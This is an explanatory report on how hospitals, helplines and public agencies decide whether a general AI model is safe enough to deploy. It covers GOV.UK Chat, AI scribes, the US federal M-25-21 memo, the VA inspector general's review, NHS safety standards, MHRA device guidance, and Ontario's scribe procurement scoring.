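# How hospitals, helplines and public agencies decide that a general AI model is safe enough to use

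## What is a deployer deciding when it adopts a general model?

A general model is an AI model, usually a language model, that its developer built for many uses rather than one. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Hospitals now use general models to write up consultations, advice charities use them to look up the rules on benefits and debt, and government agencies use them to answer questions from the public. These organisations rarely make the model themselves, so they buy or license it, often as part of another company's product. An organisation that uses a model in its own service is a *deployer*, and the company that sells it the model, or a product built on it, is the *vendor*.

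Before a deployer uses a general model with patients or callers, someone there has to conclude that it is safe enough. Laws and accreditation rules settle part of that question, depending on the country and the use, and the deployer has to decide the rest. In *AI Governance*, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a non-profit that brought together leaders from ten healthcare organisations, calls this a "flipped responsibility", meaning that the health system, rather than the vendor or the regulator, has to show that the AI works.

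### Model, product and service

*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), for example, describes how the Government Digital Service (GDS) built GOV.UK Chat, an assistant in the British government's mobile app. The assistant uses a language model from the AI company Anthropic. GDS gave the model written instructions to answer only from government guidance, and added a search step that finds relevant GOV.UK pages and passes them to the model. A router separates greetings and requests for advice from questions that the guidance can answer. One filter blocks inappropriate questions before the model responds, and another checks the response before the user sees it.

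All of that together is the product. The service also includes the people who open the app with a question about childcare or tax, the links they can follow to check an answer, and the staff who review conversations that monitoring has flagged.

The government's help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), states that the product runs on the same language model as Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot. Claude will discuss almost anything, while GOV.UK Chat declines questions outside government guidance. The model behind the product can also change. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that GOV.UK Chat first used the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude. Its accuracy score meanwhile rose from 76% to 90%, and in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) GDS credits both its own data scientists and better underlying models. The 90% is therefore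 a score for one version of Claude with GOV.UK Chat's instructions, searching government guidance, rather than for Claude in general.

Safety also depends on what people do with a model's output. Suppose a model gives the wrong deadline for appealing against a benefits decision. If the error is in a draft letter, an experienced adviser will probably notice and correct it. But someone who reads it on their phone and was planning to appeal next week may miss the real deadline and lose the chance to appeal.

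Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general point in the title of their 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, though their main concern was misuse. Safety engineers had held this view for longer. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without the context in which it operates. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and responses without considering who the user is. This is one reason results on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method) often fail to predict how a system performs in use.

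Tests of the model on its own are still useful. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish "upstream" work, such as checking whether a model will produce harmful content in any setting, from "downstream" work on a system in its context of use. A deployer mostly has to rely on the developer for the upstream work, but it has to do the downstream work itself because nobody else has its users.

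*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* suggests that in many safety-critical settings the logical choice may be a simpler system that engineers can analyse, rather than a general model. Whether that lowers quality has to be tested. When a reader asked GDS why it had not hosted its own open model, the product's manager, Sam Dub, replied that the team had tested a range of models, including open ones, and chosen for accuracy at an acceptable speed.

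### Drafting, advising, answering

The uses that deployers make of general models differ in how many informed people stand between the output and the person it affects.

Having the model draft text for staff to review leaves the most protection in place. In hospitals, the common example is the AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to make sure that users review and approve every output before anything further is done with it. The clinician was in the room and can check the draft against memory. Errors still matter, and the guidance gives the example of a scribe that records a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. At National Debtline, a British debt advice helpline, advisers tried a tool that writes up the advice given on a call. *Harnessing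 AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (Joseph, 2026) reports that, of more than 500 letters, over 45% were ready to send unchanged and another 47% needed at most two or three minutes' editing. Those figures measure how much the advisers edited, not how many mistakes they missed.

Advising staff is riskier, because the person asking usually doesn't know the answer and is badly placed to spot a wrong one. Caddy is an assistant that a British government AI team built with local branches of Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with debt, benefits and housing. An adviser asks it a question during a client's enquiry, and it replies with references to approved guidance. *Introducing Caddy* explains that a supervisor checks each reply before the adviser sees it. In early results from a randomised trial, 80% of replies were good enough to pass on without revision, so advisers rely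 heavily on the supervisor to catch the other 20%.

When the system answers the public directly, only the person who asked checks the answer. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat received more than 15,000 questions between its quiet release in March 2026 and its official launch in May, and that it performed as well as it had in the pilot. At 90% accuracy, that probably means hundreds of answers fell below GDS's standard. The standard is strict, and many of the answers GDS counts as inaccurate are correct but incomplete. Some hospitals have not gone this far. Neal Chawla of WakeMed, a hospital system in North Carolina, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* that WakeMed has not yet deployed AI that reaches a patient without a human in between.

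This ordering doesn't account for how much harm a mistake could do. A mistake in a drafted discharge letter can easily do more damage than one in a public answer about driving licences, so a deployer has to weigh the potential harm as well.

### Who knows what, and who answers for harm

The information needed to judge a model's safety is scattered. The developer knows how it trained the model and how the model performed in its own tests, but it keeps much of this private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers' openness each year, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers tend to publish test results. A hospital would most like to know how people use the models after release and with what effect, but this is among the information developers share least.

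The product vendor, sometimes the same company, knows what it built around the model and where the product has failed for other customers. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises hospitals to ask for this information, including known failure modes and the patient groups for whom the product is less accurate. The deployer knows its own patients or callers and how its staff actually work. The individual professional knows the case but may know almost nothing about the tool; AHRQ notes that clinicians sometimes get new technology with minimal explanation or training. These gaps in knowledge are clearest after something goes wrong. As the lawyer Alaap Shah points out in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS*, developers often hold the logs and performance data that a hospital would need to explain a failure.

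The party that knows the most about a model is not necessarily the one liable for its errors. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), malpractice law in the United States generally holds the physician responsible for negligence, whether or not AI was involved, while hospitals may share the risk and vendors face limited exposure. Contracts can also shift responsibility away from vendors. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes *Sampson v. HeartWise*, in which the court held that a developer owed no duty of care for interpreting scans or making diagnoses because its software licence left final responsibility for both with the clinic. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warns that vendors also try to disclaim responsibility for outputs, particularly where the customer has modified or fine-tuned the model.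 Adapting the product to its own patients may therefore be safer for a deployer but weaken its claim against the vendor.

Under NHS England's guidance, liability for an AI scribe's error may default to the hospital trust if nobody can establish another liable party or the supplier lacks cover, though the trust can still sue the supplier. The European Union is moving some of the burden back to suppliers. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the new directive, due in national law by 9 December 2026, extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to software. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform* adds that claimants can pursue the makers of defective components, potentially including the developer of a model inside somebody else's product. It is hard to predict how courts will handle any of this. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk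 from Healthcare AI* analysed 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software and describes the case law as sparse.

### Counting errors

Deployers need a few measures to discuss errors. Suppose a helpline uses a model to flag messages from people at risk of suicide, and 50 of 1,000 incoming messages are from people at risk. Suppose, too, that a hospital uses an AI scribe to draft 200 notes. All the counts below are invented.

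| Measure | Meaning | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the system flags | 45 of 50 messages from people at risk | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged | 855 of 950 other messages | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that are true cases | 45 of 140 flagged messages | 32% |
| Hallucination rate | Share of statements in the output that the source material does not support | 60 of 4,000 statements in the notes | 1.5% |
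| Omission rate | Share of relevant facts in the source material that the output leaves out | 150 of 3,000 relevant facts in the consultations | 5% |

The third row surprises people because two flags in three are false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. This happens because far more messages come from people who are not at risk than from people who are. Positive predictive value therefore depends on how common at-risk messages are in a given setting. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages came from people at risk, the same model would correctly flag 9 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so only one flag in twelve would be right.

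The hallucination rate depends on whether one counts statements or notes. If 200 notes contain 4,000 statements and 60 of those are unsupported, the rate is 1.5% of statements, but 30% of notes if each unsupported statement is in a different note. A vendor could accurately report either number. In both, an invented allergy counts the same as an invented remark about the weather.

### Safe compared with what?

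The model in the table misses 5 of the 50 people at risk. If trained staff now read every message promptly and miss 2, handing the job to the model would mean missing 3 more. If messages now sit unread until morning, the model would find 45 people whom nobody would have found that night. The same model can therefore look better or worse than current practice depending on the comparator, meaning whatever the deployer measures it against.

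For a helpline, the alternative to using an AI model is sometimes that nobody answers. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the national American crisis line. Counsellors answered about 90% of calls in September 2025, but the rate for individual states ranged from about 57% to 100%, and the monthly rate for online chats had fallen as low as 70% since 2022. Not every unanswered contact leaves a person without help, since some people change their minds and some connections fail. Almost any system looks good compared with no answer, so the comparison is a weak test. A bad reply to a suicidal person can do harm that silence would not, and hiring more counsellors is another way to answer more contacts.

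Other deployers compare products. GDS reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. That matters if people would otherwise ask those assistants, but much less if they would have phoned the department. In the Caddy trial, advisers with the tool were 1.5 times more likely to resolve a client's issue than advisers without it. This is closer to what a deployer needs, because it compares two ways of running the service. IHI would have health systems ask how little benefit and how much risk of harm they would accept.

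### From documents to full use

Deployers usually begin by checking documents. Valley Health System in New Jersey, for example, requires vendors to complete a questionnaire on model design, bias, retraining and hallucinations, according to Becker's Hospital Review. An internal task force then issues a risk assessment.

The deployer then carries out local validation, testing the system on its own data, users and workflow before relying on it. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework* describes one way to do this for a text-message service that helps people stop smoking. The team decides in advance what results the system must reach for approval, sends the model both relevant and off-topic prompts, has experts review the replies, and records the decision so that it can repeat the process after the model changes.

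In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases while staff record its output but do not use it. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for checking local performance and fairness, and whether the system fits the workflow. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that ran a chest X-ray system this way, hidden from radiologists, and used the findings to prepare its safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies but no formal guidelines, and comparatively few of the studies checked outputs against what was clinically true of the patient. Silent trials suit a scribe, which can draft every note while hidden, better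 than a chatbot, because a trial that hides the chatbot's replies cannot record how users would have answered them.

A pilot lets a limited group rely on the output. NHS England allows pilots of AI scribes to run for up to four months and does not let suppliers use these pilots to avoid compliance. One hospital that built a language model into its health records started with 28 physicians for a month, then opened it to the whole hospital, where 1,028 people used it. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* states that the study measured adoption and not clinical outcomes, so other hospitals cannot use it to judge whether patients were better off.

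Once a model is in full use, the deployer monitors it, and AHRQ advises hospitals to compare its live performance with the vendor's figures. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that third parties may update a model outside the deployer's control, so staff may later be using a different model from the one the deployer approved. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that deployers consider validating again after any change to the model, its instructions or its knowledge sources.

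## What do rules and accreditation require before use?

Most rules sort AI systems into categories and require testing before use for only some of them, so the testing a system gets depends on how it is classified. US federal agencies classify a system by what staff do with its output, while medical device regulators look mainly at what the manufacturer sells it for. General models are hard to classify either way, because a nurse can use the same chat window to write a leaving card and to summarise a patient's chemotherapy.

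### The US federal memo on high-impact AI

Federal agencies in the United States follow a memorandum usually called M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It replaced a Biden administration memo but kept much of it, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The earlier memo had separate categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety. The new one has a single category, *high-impact AI*, for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

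A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, and decisions about who can receive federal benefits. An official who thinks a listed use isn't high-impact has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency has to publish a summary. But the presumption covers a listed use only if the AI is a principal basis for an agency decision or action. An official who believes a tool merely helps staff can therefore conclude that the presumption doesn't apply and give no written explanation.

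Once an agency classes a use as high-impact, it must test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. Agencies that license a general model usually can't inspect it, so the memo allows them to send it questions and study the answers, or to give the vendor test data and get the results back. The second method is cheaper, but the vendor runs the test.

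The agency also has to write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when the agency will reassess it. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After that, the agency must monitor the system, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight, give affected people a way to appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public.

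An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to the White House budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply those practices where it can. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that their existing high-impact systems complied, and must stop using any that don't.

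Under the memo, an agency needs a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level". The memo gives no numerical cutoff, so the agency has to work out for itself what that level is.

### Veterans Affairs and its chat tools

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides healthcare to former members of the US armed forces. It gives staff two general chat tools that they may use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. In October 2025 the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, began examining how clinicians used them. It warned of a risk to patient safety in January 2026 and published its full findings in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

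The tools were popular, and an internal discussion site for VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days. VA couldn't measure how much of the tools' use was clinical, so the inspectors looked at an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts, the instructions that users type into a chat tool. They classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical, of which 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes. People chose which prompts to upload, so the figures can't show what share of all use was clinical, but they do show that staff were sharing prompts for writing medical records. VA offered general tips on writing prompts, but nobody centrally checked the prompts or their output.

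VA was meanwhile piloting an AI scribe, which it classed as high-impact and so subjected to the testing, impact assessment, monitoring and oversight that M-25-21 requires. It did not class VA GPT or Copilot Chat as high-impact. A clinician with a transcript of a consultation could therefore use a colleague's untested prompt to get a similar note from either chat tool, without any of those safeguards.

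VA leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that individual users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors argued that the comparison was flawed because a search engine finds links to websites, while these tools turn their sources into new text, such as an entry in a patient's record. The comparison also fails because a doctor who opens that record a year later can't tell which sentences a chat tool wrote, whereas someone who follows a search result can see which website it came from.

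The leaders gave another reason, which the inspectors took more seriously. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This fairly reflects part of M-25-21, which tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy and let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risks. But the memo also requires precautions in proportion to the risk, and the inspectors thought VA had neglected that requirement.

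After the January warning, a VA official told Nextgov that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care (*VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*). Under M-25-21, however, a use can be high-impact even when a human decides. The words "principal basis" are still open to interpretation. A doctor who was in the room may not base any decision on a drafted note, but the next doctor, who wasn't there, may have little else to rely on. VA could have used this ambiguity to argue that neither the scribe nor the chat tools were high-impact, but treating them differently is much harder to defend when they do the same job.

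The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat during the review to go through interview transcripts and documents. They used prompts that colleagues had evaluated and compared the output with the sources. They concluded that their use was not high-impact because the tool was not the principal basis for any decision. A VA doctor might make the same argument about a note that she corrects before signing, but her prompt may have come from an app where nobody had evaluated it.

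No one knows how often the chat tools made mistakes at VA. The inspectors took their error rates from a published study of AI-written clinical notes, which found hallucinations at a rate of 1.5% and judged 44% of them major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The inspectors also searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found none that mentioned AI. This is poor evidence that the tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI and VA could not identify records that staff had written with it. The official responsible for AI at VA's National Center for Patient Safety had managed to get only one meeting about AI with the office in charge of digital health.

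The inspectors made three recommendations to the head of VA's health service:

1. Review how staff use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are permissible, and set out who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should apply to the chat tools.
3. Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report problems.

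VA agreed in principle with the first recommendation and fully with the other two. It promised guidance that would require performance assessments before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring and training, with penalties for inappropriate use. It also planned to add an AI category to its safety reports. VA didn't commit in its reply to classing the chat tools as high-impact, although it promised many of the steps that high-impact tools require. The target date for all three recommendations is April 2027, fifteen months after the first warning.

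VA applied the high-impact label often. Nextgov reports that VA's 2025 inventory classed 215 of its 367 AI uses as high-impact. The inventory also had a category for uses that VA had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, but VA listed none there. So the chat tools appear never to have gone through the written process for justifying such a decision.

### England's two safety files

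Hospitals in England have to consider clinical safety for nearly any new IT system, whether or not it contains AI. The NHS standard DCB0129 covers the supplier's responsibilities, and DCB0160 covers those of the organisation that deploys the system.

DCB0129 requires the supplier to appoint a clinical safety officer, identify how its product could harm patients, and record each hazard and the action taken to address it in a *hazard log*. The supplier then presents its safety case in a clinical safety case report. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the deploying hospital has a right to see this report. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, does not give the hospital a right to see the manufacturer's full risk file.

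The hospital then does its own version under DCB0160. The hospital needs a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a safety case, and NHS England also asks for a monitoring plan for AI scribes. The hospital's file covers hazards that the supplier can't assess from a distance. For example, a scribe may transcribe poorly when speakers have local accents or the microphone is badly placed. If it doesn't connect to the hospital's record system, staff have to copy notes across by hand and may paste one into the wrong patient's record.

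The two files overlap in what the standards call transferred controls, which are precautions that the supplier relies on the hospital to take. A supplier might list "the clinician checks every note" as its main protection against hallucinations. The hospital then has to put that check into practice, and should also find out whether a clinician with ten minutes per patient can manage it.

To decide whether a hazard is acceptable, safety teams commonly rate how likely it is and how bad the result would be, then look up the combination in a matrix. The safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* includes this one:

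| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A rating of 4 or 5 is unacceptable, and the team must eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk. It may accept a 3 only when reducing the risk further is impractical, and a 2 when further reduction would cost more than it is worth. A 1 needs no action.

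Suppose a scribe leaves a drug allergy out of a note. If that fault could kill one patient, the consequence is "major". With a low likelihood, the risk is rated 3, which the hospital may be able to accept. If the same fault could kill several patients, the consequence is "catastrophic" and the rating rises to 4, which the hospital can't accept. A hospital that uses one scribe in thousands of consultations might reasonably choose either category.

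The likelihood categories are just as vague. "Low" means that the hazard could occur but on the great majority of occasions will not. If a scribe left out an allergy in one note out of 70, that description would fit, yet a hospital producing 1,000 notes a day would have about 14 such omissions daily. The matrix has a numerical cutoff, between 3 and 4, but it applies to a score that the team reaches by judgement, and there is no fixed rule for converting a measured error rate into that score. NHS England doesn't provide such a rule in its guidance on scribes either. It suggests a target of 99.9% for the time a system is available, but tells hospitals to define their own measures of accuracy.

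Sources differ on how binding the standards are. The AI and Digital Regulations Service calls both mandatory, but according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies currently have to "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since created a stronger duty and allowed it to cover IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use those powers.

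The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before hospitals had to consider general models. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with suppliers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory and identified gaps, including the governance of AI. They also thought that compliance checks were too weak. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to the official page for DCB0160, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018).

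### When is an AI scribe a medical device?

A hospital in England also has to find out whether its AI scribe is legally a medical device. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, published guidance on this in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). A product is a device if the manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising show that it is intended for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. It isn't a device merely because it runs on a large language model or is used in a hospital.

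The MHRA gives nine examples. Five are not devices:

- a scribe that transcribes a consultation
- one that summarises it
- a tool that arranges the information into lists and forms
- one that suggests clinical codes for conditions named aloud
- one that drafts a discharge letter using the patient's record

In each case the clinician reviews the output, and the product isn't meant to add any clinical suggestion of its own.

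The other four are devices. One offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments, and another suggests diagnoses from dictation and test results. A third saves its notes without review and orders follow-up tests by itself. The fourth does the same thing as the summarising scribe that isn't a device, but it counts as one solely because its manufacturer advertises that it guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes.

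A manufacturer can't escape regulation by writing that its product is not for diagnosis if its sales material suggests otherwise. This is harder to enforce with language models, because an AI scribe may produce a diagnosis it wasn't designed to give. The MHRA says that unintended outputs and misuse don't by themselves create a new intended use, but it expects manufacturers to design products that keep to their stated purpose. A hospital's scribe could therefore sometimes produce diagnoses and still be classed as an administrative tool in law.

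If the product is a medical device, its class determines whether an outside body must certify it. Software that gives a diagnosis, or decisive information for making one, is generally class IIa or higher and needs this certification. Most other software devices are class I and don't need it. The MHRA sets no accuracy threshold for deciding what counts as a device, so the number of errors a summarising scribe makes does not affect whether it is one.

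The guidance upset many doctors. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objected that the guidance departed from earlier NHS policy, which required suppliers to register as makers of class I devices to join the national list of scribe suppliers. Critics cited in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* say doctors will have to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

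The burden on doctors is real, but class I registration would not have relieved much of it, because it never involved an outside test of accuracy. The bigger loss may be in monitoring after a product is in use. Device manufacturers must monitor their products and report serious incidents to the MHRA, but makers of non-device scribes have no such duty under device law. Hospitals will depend more on their own incident reports and on the NHS safety standards, which apply to most IT systems whether or not they are devices.

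The heads of NHS digital services and the MHRA wrote to hospitals on the day the guidance came out. Their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), lists what boards should make sure of. Staff must know that the output may be wrong and review it before anyone relies on it for care. Somebody must check whether a new feature changes the product's legal status. Contracts should let the hospital audit the supplier and respond to changes, including updates to the underlying AI model. The letter does not give boards an error rate to judge any of this by.

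VA puts its scribe in the strictest category that US federal agencies have, but in England the MHRA would probably leave a similar product outside device regulation. They differ because VA has to consider what happens to a patient whose care depends on the note, while the MHRA has to consider what the manufacturer says the product is for.

### The EU and the FDA

The European Union's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those public authorities use to decide eligibility for benefits. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital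 Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Act will also require high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it gives no figure.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explain the four conditions for the exemption, none of which concerns accuracy. The software must work with medical information but must not analyse medical images or signals. It must support a health professional, so a chatbot that advises patients can't use the exemption.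 The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. This last condition is hard to apply to a language model, which can always give reasons for its answer, because those reasons may not be what produced it. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and is not legally binding. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* notes that the FDA has also said it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

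The FDA has not decided how it will regulate generative AI that does count as a device. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions, including how to assess a model's competence before sale and how to monitor the model afterwards. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA (2026) invited comments until 19 October.

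### Accrediting the organisation

Hospitals also answer to accreditors. The Joint Commission sets standards for American healthcare and accredits hospitals against them, including VA's. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and health-system group. The VA Office of Inspector General lists its seven elements:

- formal governance of AI
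- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- ongoing monitoring of quality
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- training for staff

All seven are things for a hospital to have or do, and none requires a model to achieve a particular result. They would still have been useful at VA, where inspectors who started work a month after the guidance appeared found weaknesses in governance, monitoring and the reporting of safety events. VA's facilities held Joint Commission accreditation throughout.

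The Joint Commission went further in June 2026 and launched a certification for the responsible use of AI, which assesses the organisation, not the product. A certificate can show that a hospital has people and procedures for detecting an AI scribe that performs badly, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for the scribe's performance. Another hospital couldn't treat that certificate as evidence that the same product is safe on its own wards.

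Federal health IT officials come closer to asking for evidence about the product. Their 2025 SAFER guides, which help hospitals check the safety of their electronic records, call for "real-world testing and monitoring with local data", as the VA inspectors point out. That describes local validation, although each hospital decides what counts as a good result.

Accreditors and inspectors in other countries also concentrate on the organisation. Australia's updated accreditation standards for medical practices include mandatory criteria on AI, according to Healthed's *New mandatory criteria for AI use laid out in updated accreditation standards*. Practices must document how clinicians oversee the output and how they assess and monitor the tools, and patients must be able to withdraw their consent. In England, inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, the regulator of health and social care,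 may check whether staff have been trained in a new technology and can report problems with it. NHS England notes that the underlying regulations are the same whether or not a service uses AI.

A local crisis centre that wants to answer calls for the American 988 Lifeline needs accreditation, certification or a licence from an outside body. The network's standards were written with human counsellors in mind, and cover areas such as their training, their supervision and how they respond to someone in immediate danger. It is unclear whether the current standards mention AI or set any figure that a model would have to meet. A centre considering a model should ask its accreditor and the network's administrator about both points before it signs a contract, because its existing accreditation covers its counsellors but not its software.

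## How do buyers compare products, and how much does accuracy count?

Regulators and accreditors seldom say how accurate a general model has to be, so each buyer decides how much weight to give accuracy relative to security, price, features and other criteria. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, a public purchasing agency in Canada, drew up a list of approved AI scribes for doctors and other clinicians. The agency gave accuracy 4% of the marks, and all 20 products it approved had made errors in its own test.

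### How Ontario scored the scribes

Clinics and hospitals can buy from the list between April 2025 and April 2028, though they may also buy scribes that aren't on it. Supply Ontario ran the competition in consultation with the Ministry of Health, Ontario Health and OntarioMD.

Vendors went through two stages. In the first, they declared that their products met a set of mandatory requirements. One of these, according to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, was that a scribe must generate "detailed, high-quality notes reflecting the full patient visit". Vendors that declared compliance moved to the second stage, where evaluators scored them out of 530. The pass mark was 371 (70%).

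| Criterion | Maximum score | Average of the 20 approved vendors | Average as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 86% |
| Data privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 | 69% |
| Security, including outside audits and risk assessments | 93 | 55 | 59% |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 | 89% |
| Clinical format, such as templates and handling several speakers | 47 | 43 | 91% |
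| Business, such as ease of use, training and pricing | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Total | 530 | 405 | 76% |

Presence in Ontario counted for almost eight times as much as accuracy. It covered seven questions on matters such as the vendor's ownership, headquarters, local partnerships and experience in the province. Those questions don't measure how accurate the notes are, though a government may reasonably want to support local firms, and a nearby vendor may be easier to reach when something breaks. Vendors could also lose up to 53 points for requesting changes to Supply Ontario's standard contract, compared with a maximum of 20 for inaccurate notes.

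### Total scores and minimum scores

A vendor that scored zero on security, accuracy and bias would lose 123 points (93 + 20 + 10). With full marks on everything else, it would still pass with 407 points, 36 above the pass mark. The auditor pointed out that this was possible because Supply Ontario had set a pass mark for the total but no minimum for any single criterion.

A total score lets a vendor make up for weakness in one area with strength in another, which is sensible when the buyer would accept the trade. For example, a clinic might accept fewer note templates in return for a lower price. But no clinic would accept that having a head office in Toronto makes up for a vendor's product putting the wrong drug in a patient's record.

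A minimum score on a criterion prevents vendors from making up for a low score there with points elsewhere. If Supply Ontario had required 70% for accuracy as well as for the total, each vendor would have needed 14 points out of 20 for the accuracy of its notes. The approved vendors averaged 12, so many of them would presumably have failed.

Giving accuracy more weight would not have had the same effect unless the increase was very large. The pass mark was 70%, so a zero on one criterion was certain to exclude a vendor only if that criterion carried more than 30% of the points. Accuracy would have had to go from 20 points to at least 160 out of 530. Presence in Ontario carried exactly 30%, so a vendor with no presence there could still pass with 371 points, but only with full marks on everything else.

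Weights matter more when a buyer has to pick one winner, because a few points can decide the contract. Supply Ontario was making a list of vendors, so a vendor only had to reach the pass mark.

### Two recordings

The 20 points for accuracy depended on a single exercise. Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between health professionals and patients. The vendors ran the recordings through their products offline and sent back the notes, with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

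Among the 20 products that Supply Ontario went on to approve:

- 9 hallucinated. Some notes contained referrals for therapy or orders for blood tests that nobody had mentioned.
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and 6 of those did so in both.

One invented statement was "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recordings. Another doctor reading that note could conclude that someone had examined the patient for lumps and found none.

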